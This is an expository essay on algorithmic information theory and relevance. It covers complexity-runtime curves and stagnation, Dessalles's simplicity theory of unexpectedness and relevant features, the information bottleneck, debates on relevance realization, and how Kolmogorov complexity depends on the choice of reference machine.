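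Herrmann and Schmidhuber then plot Kʳ(x), the length of the shortest program that prints x within r steps, against r. When r is very small, the shortest program contains a copy of x, so the curve starts near the length of x. Raising the step limit doesn't rule out any program, so the curve never rises, and it eventually reaches K(x). A drop at r means that a shorter program exists but needs about r steps to run. For the digits of π, the curve falls by thousands of bits once r is large enough to compute them. They call the region on and above this curve the complexity-runtime profile of x.

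Strings with the same Kolmogorov complexity can have very different curves. Vereshchagin and Shen (2015), in *Algorithmic statistics revisited*, distinguish "shallow" strings, whose curves fall early, from "deep" ones, whose structure only an observer with a lot of computing power can see. A random string followed by a long run of zeros is shallow, because a fast program can fill in the zeros. They prove that almost any simple descending curve belongs to some string, but they know no better example of the most extreme deep strings than the one their proof constructs.

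The idea of depth comes from Charles Bennett. Vereshchagin and Shen recount that he was looking for a measure of a message's value, and gave the example of a table of the positions of the Moon and planets over the next hundred years. The table contains no more information than the equations and starting positions used to calculate it, but it saves its owner from doing the calculation.

### Why a long wait is a bad sign

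Herrmann and Schmidhuber turn the curve into a prediction using a link between running time and Kolmogorov's structure function. The busy-beaver number BB(i) is the longest time any program of i bits can run before halting. If x has a model of i bits and a residual of j bits, a program of about i + j bits can print x within about BB(i) steps, up to a term that grows with the logarithm of the string's length. An observer can therefore follow the curve by model size instead of running time, and the last drop comes where the model size equals the string's sophistication.

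The description of the 1,000-bit string with 700 ones falls from 1,000 bits to 886 once the model has 10 bits. If an observer has followed the curve up to a model size of 86 bits and seen no other drop, the distance since the last drop is 76 bits. Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this distance the stagnation length.

We can estimate the chance of another drop by counting strings. If no further drop comes, 876 of the 886 bits are noise and can take almost any values, so about 2⁸⁷⁶ strings have this curve. If another drop is still to come, the final description has at most 885 bits, and the model takes up at least 86 of them, leaving at most 799 for noise. Adding up all the possible later drops gives only about 2⁸⁰¹ strings. If all strings of the same length are equally likely, the chance of another drop is about 1 in 2⁷⁵.

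Each extra bit of stagnation halves this chance, because a later drop requires more structure and leaves fewer bits free for noise. The calculation is closely related to the earlier result that highly sophisticated strings are rare. It also implies that the rest of the record has almost no effect on the chance of another drop. A string with ten large drops is no more likely to drop again than a string with one small drop, if their last drops came at the same point.

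### Three priors

These chances depend on a prior, the probability of meeting each string in the first place. Herrmann and Schmidhuber compare three. The length prior corresponds to typing x itself at random, so it favours short strings and treats strings of equal length alike. The algorithmic prior is Solomonoff's distribution, which favours strings with short programs. The speed prior also penalizes programs that run for a long time. For the string with 700 ones, after 76 bits of stagnation, their formulas give:

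| Prior | Chance of another drop | Expected final length if one comes |
|---|---|---|
| Length | about 2⁻⁷⁵ | 884 bits |
| Algorithmic | about 2⁻⁶⁵ | 486 bits |
| Speed | practically zero | about 486 bits |

The chance of another drop falls exponentially with stagnation under both the length and algorithmic priors, but the drop's likely size depends on the prior. Under the length prior, most possible strings have only a small drop to come, because a larger drop leaves fewer bits for noise. The algorithmic prior cancels this effect by giving a string of complexity k a weight of about 2⁻ᵏ, so small and large drops are about equally likely. On average, another drop would save 400 bits under the algorithmic prior and 2 bits under the length prior.

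Let k be the current description length and t the model size that the observer has reached. Herrmann and Schmidhuber calculate that the algorithmic prior makes another drop more likely by a factor of about k − t − 1, and makes the expected progress larger by a factor of about

¼ (k − t − 1)(k − t).

In the example, k − t is 800, so the factors are 799 and about 160,000. The second factor grows roughly as the square of the number of bits that could still disappear, but about 17 more bits of stagnation would still cancel it.

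Under the speed prior there is practically no hope of progress, because a later drop in description length needs a program that runs for an astronomically long time. Herrmann and Schmidhuber think this is partly an artefact of using busy-beaver numbers, and expect a milder decline at realistic running times.

The exponential fall is better supported than the quadratic advantage. The theorems that count strings are accurate only up to a factor that grows as a power of the string's length. Over a long enough stagnation, the exponential fall exceeds any such factor, but the quadratic advantage is itself no larger than a power of the length, so it could be within the margin of error. For a string of 1,000 bits, that margin would include a factor of a million. Herrmann and Schmidhuber get their ratio by assuming that the unknown factor is the same under both priors and cancels. But small drops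 dominate under the length prior, while drops of every size matter under the algorithmic one, and the theorems don't guarantee that the factor is the same for both. The advantage is plausible, but these theorems alone don't establish its size.

### Experiments with small programs

Nobody can run a computation for a busy-beaver number of steps, except for the very smallest programs, so Herrmann and Schmidhuber also looked for the same pattern at ordinary running times. They chose three simple kinds of computer, each universal in principle, and ran every program up to a certain size:

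| System | How it works | Programs included | Number run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-tag system | Reads the first letter of a word, deletes the first two and adds letters at the end according to a rule | All sets of rules with a combined length of up to 13, starting from "aaa" | About 120 million |
| Rule 110 | Updates a ring of 512 black or white cells | All starting patterns of up to 25 bits | About 34 million |
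| Brainfuck | A programming language with eight one-character instructions | All programs of up to 11 instructions, without the one that reads input | About 2.3 billion |

Each program could run for up to 100,000 steps. A Rule 110 program halted when the ring returned to an earlier state, and that state was its output. When several programs with different running times produced the same output, Herrmann and Schmidhuber could draw that output's curve of program length against time. They then calculated how much further the curve fell, on average, after a given number of steps without a drop. They gave the outputs different weights to imitate the three priors.

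In all three systems, recent progress predicted further progress, and the average remaining progress shrank as the wait grew. The effect was strongest under the algorithmic prior. Under the speed prior, the outlook for further progress was better than in the theory, especially for Rule 110, where patterns need time to form and interact, so no program finishes very quickly.

These results support the direction of the prediction, but they are a weak test of the mathematics. Herrmann and Schmidhuber present them as curves and don't estimate the rate of the decline or check the quadratic factor. The programs have at most 25 bits or 11 instructions, so no curve can fall far. Some decline is also likely even if the theory is wrong, because every curve eventually becomes flat, and the longest waits come mostly from curves that have already finished falling. A better test would compare these results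 with results from curves whose drops came at random times.

The experiments also didn't involve a system that learns. Herrmann and Schmidhuber suggest that training steps, steps of written reasoning and model size could all serve as running time in a neural network. The total description length stays level when a network merely memorises its data and drops when the network makes a real discovery. If this is right, a system should prioritise whatever most recently produced a breakthrough. Existing methods often favour whatever produced the largest recent improvement, so researchers could test the two rules against each other.

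### Running times and content

The busy-beaver clock is a larger problem for the theory than its authors suggest. They use it because it removes the dependence on any particular computer, and they acknowledge that the running times are mostly impossible in practice. But the clock also hides nearly everything that happens at feasible running times. Vereshchagin and Shen show that increasing a running time from r to 2ʳ steps moves the clock forward by at most a constant number of bits, and the same is true of any other computable increase. The theorems don't account for differences of that size, so they can't be used to decide whether an agent should stop after an hour or continue for a year.

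This leaves out cases like the digits of π, which Bennett gave as an example of an object with a non-trivial history. On the busy-beaver clock, the program for π finishes almost at once, so the digits count as shallow. The practical advice to follow recent progress therefore depends on the experiments rather than the proofs.

The theory also considers only the shape of the curve and ignores the object's content. Suppose a mathematician has spent a month on an encrypted file and a table of unexplained numbers without making progress on either. Their curves look the same, but the mathematician has good reason to keep working on the table. In *Position* (2026), an earlier version of the paper, Herrmann and Schmidhuber call this "a valid critique", but reply that knowledge of the content amounts to a different prior, which an experienced agent can learn for each kind of object. For example, an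 agent might expect steady progress on a mathematical proof and an early plateau on noisy data.

That reply is reasonable, but it loses much of the generality. The exponential fall is a result for particular priors, and a prior that reflects the content could make a long wait almost harmless. Herrmann and Schmidhuber themselves doubt that recency is all that matters in the real world, because people don't expect a long, steady run of discoveries to end abruptly. They think living things and the weather may have structure at so many levels that each discovery leads to another, and that the whole record of progress should count for such objects. Nobody has yet defined a prior that favours such objects.

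Their artificial examples, the Mandelbrot set and Conway's Game of Life, fit this idea less well. A short program can generate each in a reasonable time, so for an observer who knows the rule, the description of any picture it produces can hardly get any shorter. Yet people who know the rules still find both fascinating. Either they haven't compressed the pictures as well as the rules would allow, or something other than compression progress keeps them interested.

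## What separates a relevant feature from an irrelevant property

Unexpectedness applies to a whole situation, but nobody reports a whole situation. Someone who announces that the neighbours have an electric car usually leaves out its colour and the number of the house. Dessalles has a rule for choosing what to include. A feature f is relevant to a situation s if

Cw(f(s)) − C(f) > 0.

Here Cw(f(s)) is the number of bits the world needs to make f true of s, and C(f) is the number the observer needs to pick out the concept f. A relevant feature therefore takes more bits to bring about than to pick out.

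Dessalles states the rule without deriving it, but it follows from two inequalities and an extra assumption. The world can produce s by making f true and then settling everything else. The observer can describe s by naming f and then adding whatever is still missing. There may be shorter routes, so

Cw(s) ≤ Cw(f(s)) + Cw(s|f(s))

C(s) ≤ C(f) + C(s|f(s)).

If there are no shorter routes, both lines become equations, and subtracting one from the other gives

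U(s) = [Cw(f(s)) − C(f)] + [Cw(s|f(s)) − C(s|f(s))].

The first bracket is f's contribution to unexpectedness, and the rule requires it to be positive. If there are shorter routes, the subtraction fails, because subtracting one upper bound from another doesn't bound the difference. In one important case, where f alone singles out s, we don't need to assume that there are no shorter routes. C(s) is then at most C(f). Cw(s) is at least Cw(f(s)), because a situation can't be easier to produce than one of its own features. U(s) is therefore at least Cw(f(s)) − C(f).

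Dessalles's example is a man called Ryan who is eating a hot-dog. If Ryan chose freely from 16 sandwiches, producing his choice took 4 bits. An observer who finds 16 kinds of food equally familiar also needs 4 bits to name it, so the hot-dog isn't worth mentioning. But if the observer knows that Ryan is a Muslim who doesn't eat pork, the hot-dog has to be explained by some story, such as a mix-up over the order. If the simplest story takes 12 bits, the hot-dog scores 8, because naming it still takes only 4.

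The same idea measures how firmly an observer holds a belief. Dessalles defines the mutability of a fact as minus the number of bits needed to produce its opposite. The belief that one's bank balance is positive is fairly mutable, since a forgotten bill could make it false, and much more mutable than the belief that Paris is the capital of France.

Naming a feature always adds to the description length. Dessalles (2008), in *Conceptual Complexity*, notes that irrelevant features lower unexpectedness and that listeners react to them with incomprehension. If a feature was already true, Cw(f(s)) is zero, so the feature can't score above zero.

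The rule therefore depends on what the observer treats as settled. Dessalles (2008) felt compelled to tell his family that their next-door neighbour had an electric car. "Next door" takes no bits to produce as a fact about the neighbour, who already lived there, so it scores below zero. It takes many bits as a fact about the car's owner, who could have lived anywhere in town, so it scores well. Only the second reading explains why "next door" belongs in the story, but the definition provides no basis for choosing it.

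### The heaviest fish

Suppose an angler pulls one fish at random from a pond of 1,000. Producing any particular fish takes about 10 bits, so the features that single it out differ only in how easy they are to describe:

| Feature of the fish | Bits to produce | Bits to describe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The heaviest | 10 | 3 | 7 |
| The 437th heaviest | 10 | 13 | −3 |
| Its own pattern of scales | 10 | 10 | 0 |

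Describing a fish as the heaviest takes 3 bits if that is one of eight equally familiar ways for a fish to stand out. Describing the 437th heaviest fish takes the same 3 bits for the idea of ranking by weight, plus 10 for its rank. A fish's scale pattern is just as rare as the record weight, since no other fish has it. But the pattern adds no surprise, because the angler can only describe it by picking it out from the 1,000 patterns in the pond. Every object is unique in countless ways like this, so uniqueness alone is a poor guide to relevance.

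Dessalles (2008), in *The Fish story effect (atypicality)*, extends the calculation to things that are unusual without being records. If weights follow a bell curve, a fish k standard deviations above the average gains about

0.72k² + log₂ k + 1.33

bits, less the bits needed to describe the feature. That is about 5 bits for two standard deviations and 9 for three. The feature also has to be simple for the person concerned. The Louisiana crayfish has as many as 200 chromosomes, which may amaze a geneticist, but most people would need so many bits to grasp the feature that little surprise would remain.

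The class must also be simple to describe. The heaviest fish in the pond is worth reporting, but the heaviest fish caught there by a left-handed angler on a Tuesday is much less so, because describing that class cancels most of the gain. Dessalles suggests testing this on collections of records such as the *Guinness Book*.

All this assumes that weight had no influence on which fish the observer saw. If a fishmonger always displays the biggest fish in the window, describing how it got there takes hardly any bits, so its size is no longer unexpected.

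### Features that matter together

A combination of features can be relevant even when none of them is relevant alone. The Simplicity Theory website gives the example of a running nun. Suppose one passer-by in 64 is a nun and one in eight is running, and that the words "nun" and "running" take 6 and 3 bits. Each feature alone scores zero, because it takes as many bits to produce as to describe. If nuns ran as often as everyone else, a running nun would also score zero, with 9 bits for each. But if only one nun in 1,000 runs, producing a running nun takes 6 + 10 = 16 bits. Describing her still takes 9, because the observer finds the word "running" just as easily when the runner is a nun, so the combination scores 7 bits.

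The extra bits come from a real dependence that the observer's vocabulary doesn't capture. Such dependences make feature selection harder because a procedure can't test features one at a time, and even thirty features have more than a billion combinations.

Dessalles's longest example is a story from a recorded conversation. A student at a college in the American Midwest had drawn a nude model in class, and a week later she and her friends saw the same model in a Chicago restaurant. Dessalles explains the storyteller's details one by one:

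| Detail | Why it helps |
|---|---|
| The restaurant visit was "just last week" | A recent event takes fewer bits to locate |
| The class was a week before that | One date helps to locate the other |
| The model was nude | Few people fit that description, so she is easy to pick out |
| It was at a Midwest college | Nude models are rare there, so the class is hard to produce |
| The meeting was in Chicago | She could have been in a great many other places |
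| "We saw her" | The listener doesn't have to identify another witness |
| "But it was her" | A mere lookalike would take more bits to describe |

The difference depends on the size of the city. If Chicago has 500,000 buildings, placing the model in a particular one takes 19 bits. If the restaurant holds 50 people, picking her out takes about 6 bits, so the difference is 13 bits. In a town with 500 buildings, it would be only about 3 bits.

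The storyteller also mentioned that the model was "in clothes", which is harder to explain. Nearly everyone in a restaurant is dressed, so this detail takes almost no bits to produce and fails the rule. Dessalles replies that no simple scenario would let someone see the same person in public both naked and dressed. That is true, but only the nakedness makes such a scenario hard to produce. The storyteller seems to have mentioned the clothes for contrast, perhaps because it is funny.

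Dessalles conjectures that every descriptive detail in a spontaneous story serves to make the story as relevant as possible. Explaining one story afterwards can't show this, because an analyst who can adjust two complexities can easily find a reason for almost any detail. A better test would predict which details speakers leave out.

### Second-order relevance

People often answer a surprising story by making it less surprising. Dessalles calls a piece of information t second-order relevant, or 2-relevant, to s if

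U(s|t) < U(s).

If someone points out that Ryan has lost his faith, the surprise of his hot dog drops from 8 bits to zero. Learning that the neighbour works for an electric-car company similarly makes the news about the car less surprising. The reply "the same thing happened to me" also counts as relevant under the definition, because it makes the event seem more common.

An argument can make an event more or less unexpected. In another recorded conversation, a French student who is about to graduate says he wants to take part in a rally next year. A friend objects that the rally is only for students. To take part, he must either still be a student or find that the rally admits other people, so his participation is at least as hard to produce as the easier of these two conditions. If the first takes 10 bits and the second takes 8, his participation takes at least 8. The objection is relevant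 because it makes his plan unexpected. He answers that people from a company called Arcade took part, which shows that outsiders can enter and removes most of the 8 bits. The friend replies that they were sponsors, which restores those bits for anyone who isn't a sponsor.

The definition admits too much because it counts no bits for assuming that t is true. Telepathy would make it easy for two colleagues to meet in a Guatemalan village, so "they are telepathic" counts as 2-relevant to their meeting. An obvious fix is to also count the bits needed to produce t, as Dessalles does when a common cause explains a coincidence. A fact that the listener already accepts would still add no bits.

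### Effect and effort

In the best-known theory of relevance in linguistics, information is more relevant to a person the more it affects their beliefs and the less mental effort it takes to process (Sperber and Wilson, 1996, *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*). Suppose a lottery has prizes of $10, $500 and $1,000. "You have won $500" is more relevant than "you have won one of the three prizes", because it has more consequences and takes no more effort to process. It is also more relevant than a riddle that gives the same news through a fact about square roots, because the riddle takes more effort.

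Dessalles objects that the theory doesn't specify how a mind would compute effect and effort. He also doubts that inference explains why his neighbour's car was news. He could infer that the neighbour might be sympathetic to the Greens, but a quarter of the town would vote for them, so that inference was worth at most 2 bits. He argues that definitions of this kind don't predict the influence of rarity or distance.

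That is only partly fair. A rare fact normally changes beliefs more than a common one, so relevance theory can account for rarity. It explains distance less well, unless neighbours matter because people have more dealings with them. Dessalles's measure gives the riddle and the plain statement the same score for anyone who can do the arithmetic, because both describe the same situation and C(s) is the length of the shortest description available. His theory applies best to events, while Sperber and Wilson's applies best to what people say about them.

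Both theories can exclude absurd properties. The philosopher Jerry Fodor defined a "fridgeon" as any particle that exists while his fridge is on, so switching on the fridge creates a new fact about every particle in the universe. Sperber and Wilson answer that nothing further follows from being a fridgeon, so the inference isn't worth the effort. Dessalles's rule gives the property a negative score, because a particle becomes a fridgeon with the flick of a switch but the concept takes many bits to describe.

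*Conversational Implicatures* (2025) develops a probabilistic model of relevance theory, in which hearers' expectations of relevance determine when they stop looking for an interpretation. It concentrates on comprehension and leaves open how speakers judge what will be relevant to others, which is what Dessalles wants to explain.

### Models and targets

In algorithmic statistics, a feature instead counts as structure if it belongs in the simplest model that gives the data their shortest two-part description, and as noise otherwise.

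A third criterion makes relevance depend on a purpose. Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, define the relevant information in a signal X as the information it gives about another variable Y. If X is a recording of speech and Y is the transcript, the words are relevant and the speaker's voice mostly isn't. If Y is the speaker's identity, it is the other way round. The method looks for a short code X̃ that minimizes

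I(X̃; X) − β I(X̃; Y),

where I is mutual information. The first term is the number of bits the code keeps about the signal, and the second is the number it keeps about the target. The weight β sets how much a bit about the target is worth. At β = 0 the best code throws everything away, and as β grows it keeps finer and finer detail.

Earlier work on lossy compression needed a distortion function, which specifies how bad each kind of error is. Tishby and colleagues object that whoever chooses this function has already chosen the relevant features. In their method, the function follows from the target variable, Y. Two signals can share a code word without losing information about Y if they give the same probabilities for Y. *Information Bottlenecks, Causal States, and Statistical Relevance Bases* (Shalizi and Crutchfield, 2000) connects this method to an older proposal by the philosopher Wesley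 Salmon about which factors are statistically relevant to an outcome.

The three criteria can give completely different results. Suppose all 1,000 fish in the pond have stripes. A random half have a red spot, and exactly those fish are poisonous. Weight is unrelated to the poison.

| Feature | Dessalles's rule, for one fish | Shortest model of the fishes' appearance | Bottleneck, with poison as the target |
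|---|---|---|---|
| Heaviest in the pond | Relevant | Noise | Dropped |
| Stripes | Irrelevant | Structure | Dropped |
| Red spot | Irrelevant | Noise | Kept |

The heaviest fish is unexpected, but any 1,000 weights drawn from a bell curve include a largest one, so it doesn't need to be in the model. The stripes belong in the model because stating them once saves repeating them for every fish. Since every fish has them, they aren't unexpected on any one fish and don't help predict which fish are poisonous. The spot takes 1 bit to produce and perhaps 3 to describe, so it fails Dessalles's rule. A list of which fish have the spot looks like a series of coin tosses, so the spot is noise in the model of their appearance.

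For the bottleneck, though, only the spot matters. A code that records only the spot keeps 1 bit about the fish and 1 bit about the poison, so it scores 1 − β. A code that also records which of eight equally common weight classes the fish is in scores 4 − β, which is always worse. A code that records nothing scores 0, so the spot is worth recording when β is above 1. If the fishmonger pays by weight and the target is the price, the code should record the weight and ignore the spot.

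Algorithmic statistics would come closer to the information bottleneck if the data also recorded which fish are poisonous. The shortest model would then include the rule that spotted fish are poisonous, because that rule saves 1,000 bits. But it would also include the stripes and every other regularity that saves more bits than it takes to describe, whether or not anyone has a use for it.

### Goals and emotion

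The main objection to using description length as a measure of relevance is that a regularity can compress the data well and still not matter to the agent. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) give an example in *Why We Care About Understanding*. Johannes Kepler compressed Tycho Brahe's records of the planets into three laws. A stenographer could also have compressed them by abbreviating the words Brahe used most, but people could learn about the planets only from Kepler's version.

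Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding, not understanding itself. In their account, a mental model should be short and should also shorten the description of future data. These requirements don't exclude the stenographer, whose abbreviations would work equally well on Brahe's next volume. They separate stenography from understanding only when the future data are the positions of planets rather than the pages of a catalogue. Their formal definition starts from observations relevant to some family of tasks, so the choice of tasks already determines much of what is relevant.

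Unexpectedness has the same problem. A pedestrian about to cross the road may see a car approaching at an ordinary speed with the number 77777 on its plate. The number is unexpected by about 13 bits, by the same calculation as for 66666 on an odometer, while the speed is not unexpected at all. Yet a pedestrian who focused only on the number would be in danger.

Dessalles acknowledged in 2011 that his definition left out emotion, and that losing ten euros is not equivalent to losing lives. His answer is to add a term. Dessalles (2008), in *Simplicity and Emotion*, gives the emotional intensity of an event as

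E(s) = Eh(s) + U(s),

where Eh(s) is the intensity it would have if it weren't unexpected. The two terms can compensate for each other. French journalists have a rule that a more distant accident needs more victims to be equally newsworthy. Doubling the distance adds 2 bits to the description, so Eh has to rise by 2 bits. If Eh grows with the logarithm of the number of victims, this takes four times as many.

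The formula also explains why a misfortune has less impact when it happens to someone else. In one of Dessalles's examples, a tile falls off a roof and damages a parked car. If the car belongs to one of the listener's 30 closest friends and the accident happened a week ago, identifying the friend takes about 5 bits and the day about 3. The story is then about 8 bits less intense than if the listener had just found the tile on their own car.

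For events that haven't happened yet, *Emotion in Good Luck and Bad Luck* (Dessalles, 2010) subtracts unexpectedness instead, so the anticipated intensity is V(s) − U(s), where V is the value at stake on a logarithmic scale. This is expected utility on a logarithmic scale, where subtracting U corresponds to multiplying the value by a probability. The formula suggests why a car's speed is relevant to the pedestrian and its plate number isn't. A high speed makes a collision easier to produce, which lowers U and raises the anticipated intensity, while the plate number affects neither. Dessalles's rule for features doesn't include anticipated intensity, but adding it is a natural extension.

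The reply works, but it depends mostly on V, which doesn't come from description length. It also risks circularity, because if Eh is calculated by subtracting U from the total intensity, it will include whatever U fails to explain. Dessalles proposes measuring Eh separately, by asking how much people would pay to make an event impossible. He also asked 61 people to complete nine stories about luck, and 19 of their 21 majority choices agreed with his predictions, but this didn't test Eh on its own.

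The other reply is that the agent's goal determines the target, Y. If the pedestrian wants to get across safely, Y is whether the car will arrive first. Speed is informative about Y and the number isn't, so the bottleneck keeps speed without any appeal to emotion. However, Tishby and colleagues assume that the joint probabilities of X and Y are known, and treat learning them as a separate problem.

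Mutual information also doesn't account for how harmful a mistake would be. A mark that appears on one fish in 1,000 and shows that it is deadly gives 0.011 bits per fish on average. A mark that appears on half the fish and shows that they taste slightly better gives 1 bit. If a bottleneck whose target includes both taste and danger had room for only one mark, it would keep the one for taste. Preventing this requires specifying how bad each mistake would be, which brings back the distortion function that the method was supposed to replace.

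### Can relevance be formalized?

These replies assume that someone can state the agent's goals and list the features it might notice. Jaeger, Riedl and colleagues (2024), in *Naturalizing relevance realization*, argue that doing this is the real problem and that no algorithm can completely solve it. They use "relevance realization" for the process by which an organism singles out what matters to it. Which properties of water matter, for example, depends on the animal as well as the water. A paramecium has to drill through what is, at its size, a thick syrup, while a porpoise has to deal with currents and drag.

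Jaeger and colleagues distinguish small worlds, where the possible features, actions and goals are fixed in advance, from the large world in which organisms live. Algorithms work only in small worlds. In the large world, nobody can list beforehand everything that might matter, and there may be endless valid ways of dividing a situation into features. Relevant features share no property that could serve as the basis for a general definition. An algorithm that has to search for them must first decide where to search, which is another problem of relevance and leads to an infinite regress. Rules of thumb don't help, because the agent still has to recognise which rule suits the situation.

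In this account, organisms escape the problem because they have to keep themselves alive. This need makes some things good or bad for them and gives them goals of their own, while a machine's goals come from outside. Jaeger and colleagues accept that algorithms can imitate parts of the process, but conclude that natural agency and cognition are not fundamentally computational.

A theorem appears to support them. The open-domain frame problem is the problem of determining which features of an open environment an agent needs to update after an action. Dietrich and Fields (2020), in *Equivalence of the Frame and Halting Problems*, prove that it is equivalent to deciding whether a program will ever halt, which no algorithm can do in general. *Separability, Contextuality, and the Quantum Frame Problem* (2023) gives the main step, which is that if no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary program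 halts, none can decide whether an arbitrary agent's solution to the frame problem will halt after an arbitrary action.

But this theorem is about a formal version of the problem, so it can hardly show that the problem can't be formalized. Kolmogorov complexity also has an exact definition, even though no algorithm can always compute it. An undecidable problem may still be manageable in most cases an agent meets.

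Relevance may have a mathematical definition even if relevant features share no common property. Jaeger and colleagues' own comparison of relevance to evolutionary fitness illustrates this. No trait makes an organism fit in every environment, but biologists still define fitness mathematically, for example by expected number of offspring. Dessalles's rule similarly defines relevance as a relation between a feature, a world and an observer, so relevant features don't have to resemble each other.

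Sperber and Wilson answered an earlier form of the regress in 1996. Fodor had asked how a mind could find all the relevant evidence without also examining the irrelevant evidence, and they replied that it doesn't find all of it. Someone choosing a dinner for Granny remembers that she likes Italian food and settles on osso buco, without recalling that she once complained about the quality of veal. Attention starts with whatever is easiest to notice or remember. Evolution and learning have made these things more likely than average to matter, so no prior search is necessary. Lines of thought then compete for resources, and those that stop producing results lose them. Sperber and Wilson admit that this would cut off some thoughts that could have proved very valuable.

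This also undermines Jaeger and colleagues' argument that organisms aren't algorithms because organisms solve the problem of relevance and algorithms can't. If organisms solve it only partly, and often miss what matters, an algorithm would only need to do as well as they do. Jaeger and colleagues could reply that organisms keep inventing new goals and ways of dividing up the world, and that no fixed starting point explains this. That seems to be their best argument, but it needs evidence that no program that learns could produce these inventions.

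*Realize What Matters* (Theologitis, Light and colleagues, 2026) turns relevance realization into a design for AI systems. Its system, R3Con, answers questions about collections of documents too long for a language model to read at once. It summarises what each document contributes to the question, then summarises each one again with the other summaries available. It then chooses a way to organise the information, such as a table or a graph, and a coding agent works out the answer.

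In one example, R3Con had to use the letters, diaries and cuttings that make up Bram Stoker's novel to identify everyone Dracula kills on the voyage to England and during his stay there. A newspaper reports an unidentified corpse tied to the helm of a ship. The report's relevance becomes clear only alongside the ship's log, in which the captain plans to tie his hands to the wheel. R3Con found all 13 victims, and none of nine rival systems did. It also beat the strongest rival by about 20 percentage points on CorpusQA and 8 on Loong, two tests of reasoning over many documents.

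R3Con shows that an algorithm can revise what it treats as relevant as it learns more, and can choose its own categories. It doesn't refute Jaeger and colleagues, because the user supplied both the question and the documents. *What active inference still can't do* (2025) concludes that no framework in cognitive science has yet resolved the problem of relevance, including active inference, a theory in which organisms act to keep their prediction errors low. This long record of failure is a reason for caution, but it is far from a proof that the problem can't be solved.

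Someone could accept the claim that only living things have goals of their own and still use expected utility, or a bottleneck with a suitable measure of error, to work out what matters to an agent whose goals are already known.

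## How far the measure depends on the observer's language and world model

A difference of a few bits can determine whether a feature counts as relevant or a situation as unexpected. Bit counts depend on the description language, so a critic may ask whether they measure anything beyond the chosen notation.

### The invariance theorem

The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Let K_A(x) and K_B(x) be the lengths of the shortest programs for x on two universal machines, A and B. Then for every string x,

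K_A(x) ≤ K_B(x) + c,

where c is the length of the shortest program that makes A imitate B. To prove it, put that program in front of B's shortest program for x, and A will print x. Exchanging the machines gives a limit in the other direction, usually with a different constant. Neither constant depends on x.

If translating between two languages adds at most 1,000 bits in either direction, the complexities of a random million-bit file in those languages differ by at most about a tenth of a percent. *The Generalized Universal Law of Generalization*, a paper on the psychology of generalization, concludes from the invariance theorem that one can ignore the particular language when specifying an object's complexity. But for short sequences, *LT^2C^2* (2013) calls the choice of machine a "fundamental problem".

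The size of the constant therefore matters. *Is Randomness "Native" to Computer Science?* (2008) quotes Kolmogorov's expectation in 1965 that reasonable machines would agree to within hundreds of bits, not tens of thousands. Tromp (2006), in *Binary Lambda Calculus and Combinatory Logic*, built some very short interpreters, which are programs that let one language run programs written in another or in itself. He compared them with older ones:

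| Interpreter | Length in bits |
|---|---|
| Combinatory logic, written in lambda calculus | 124 |
| Lambda calculus, written in itself | 210 |
| Combinatory logic, written in itself | 263 |
| Brainfuck, written in itself | 1,269 |
| Roger Penrose's universal Turing machine | 5,495 |

Lambda calculus and combinatory logic are minimal languages in which everything is a function. Tromp conjectures that the 124-bit and 210-bit interpreters for these languages are the shortest possible.

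These constants are small by the standards of the theory, but the Powerball draw of 5-6-7-8-9-10 was unexpected by only 11.5 bits, and specifying any draw takes only 25.3 bits. A constant of 124 bits therefore doesn't rule out any possible value for the draw's unexpectedness. Two sensible languages may well differ by much less than 124 bits on a particular draw, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

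There is also no general limit on the constant. *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* (Müller, 2010) starts with an ordinary universal machine and a string of a million coin tosses. It then defines a second machine that prints this string when its program is "0". If the program starts with "1", the second machine ignores that bit and behaves like the ordinary one. The second machine is still universal, but the string has a complexity of only 1 bit on it.

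The order in which the machines and the sequence are chosen matters. Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if two machines are fixed first, the complexities per symbol converge as the sequences get longer. If the sequence is fixed first and the machines are chosen afterwards, the difference "can be literally anything". Surprise at a lottery draw is a case of the second kind, because the draw is short and has already happened.

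The choice of universal machine can even change which of two strings is more complex. *Towards a stable definition of Kolmogorov-Chaitin complexity* (2008) describes a universal machine built so that a row of zeros is more complex than any other string of the same length. No machine can do this for every length, because a row of n zeros never needs much more than log₂ n bits plus a constant, while most strings need about n. But the constant can be so large that this ordering holds even for the longest strings people describe.

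### Is any machine privileged?

Müller's second machine is obviously contrived, but it is hard to define what makes it so. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) connects this problem to a riddle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An emerald is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has observed it yet. All emeralds seen so far are both green and grue. "All emeralds are green" looks simpler than "All emeralds are grue", but only in a language that has a word for green and not for grue. Similarly, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter in Python than one that prints ten zeros and then ones, but a language with different basic instructions could reverse this.

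Müller tried to remove the dependence on the choice of machine by considering how easily machines imitate each other. The contrived machine needs only 1 bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the reverse takes about a million bits. Feeding a machine one bit can turn it into a different machine whose program is everything after that bit, so random bits produce a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk visited each universal machine with a stable long-run frequency, contrived machines would be rare, and averaging over all machines would give a complexity that didn't depend on choosing one.

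Müller proved that no such frequencies exist for the set of all universal machines. He constructed an endless chain of machines in which i random bits turn the i-th machine into the next one with probability 1 − 2⁻ⁱ. A walk that starts at the first machine has at least a 29% chance of following the chain forever and never returning.

Some smaller sets of machines do have stable frequencies, but the choice of set is arbitrary, because a computable rule can swap around the outputs of any such set to give another that works just as well. Müller interprets the swap as renaming the objects that the strings describe. For example, one physicist might list the positions of a gas's particles before their velocities, and another might do the reverse. Müller concludes that every attempt to remove the constants must fail. His theorems cover only his own method, but the argument is persuasive, since a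 method that ignores what the strings stand for gives no basis for preferring one set of names.

*Ultimate Intelligence Part I* (2015) proposes using the physical universe as the reference machine, so that a message's complexity is the volume of the smallest device that can compute it. This avoids choosing a programming language, but someone still has to decide which physical states count as which message. *Lecture notes on descriptional complexity and randomness* (2021) offers the more modest option of limiting the size of the machines, which puts a single limit on all the constants, though that limit could still be much larger than 11.5 bits.

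### Two machines in one formula

Dessalles doesn't need a privileged machine, because in his theory the description machine is "bound to be the observer". This is a good answer to Müller, since a psychological theory should use the language that people actually have. *Ultimate Intelligence Part I* similarly allows the reference machine to represent an observer's subjective knowledge. But if the machine has to be the observer, the invariance theorem no longer applies.

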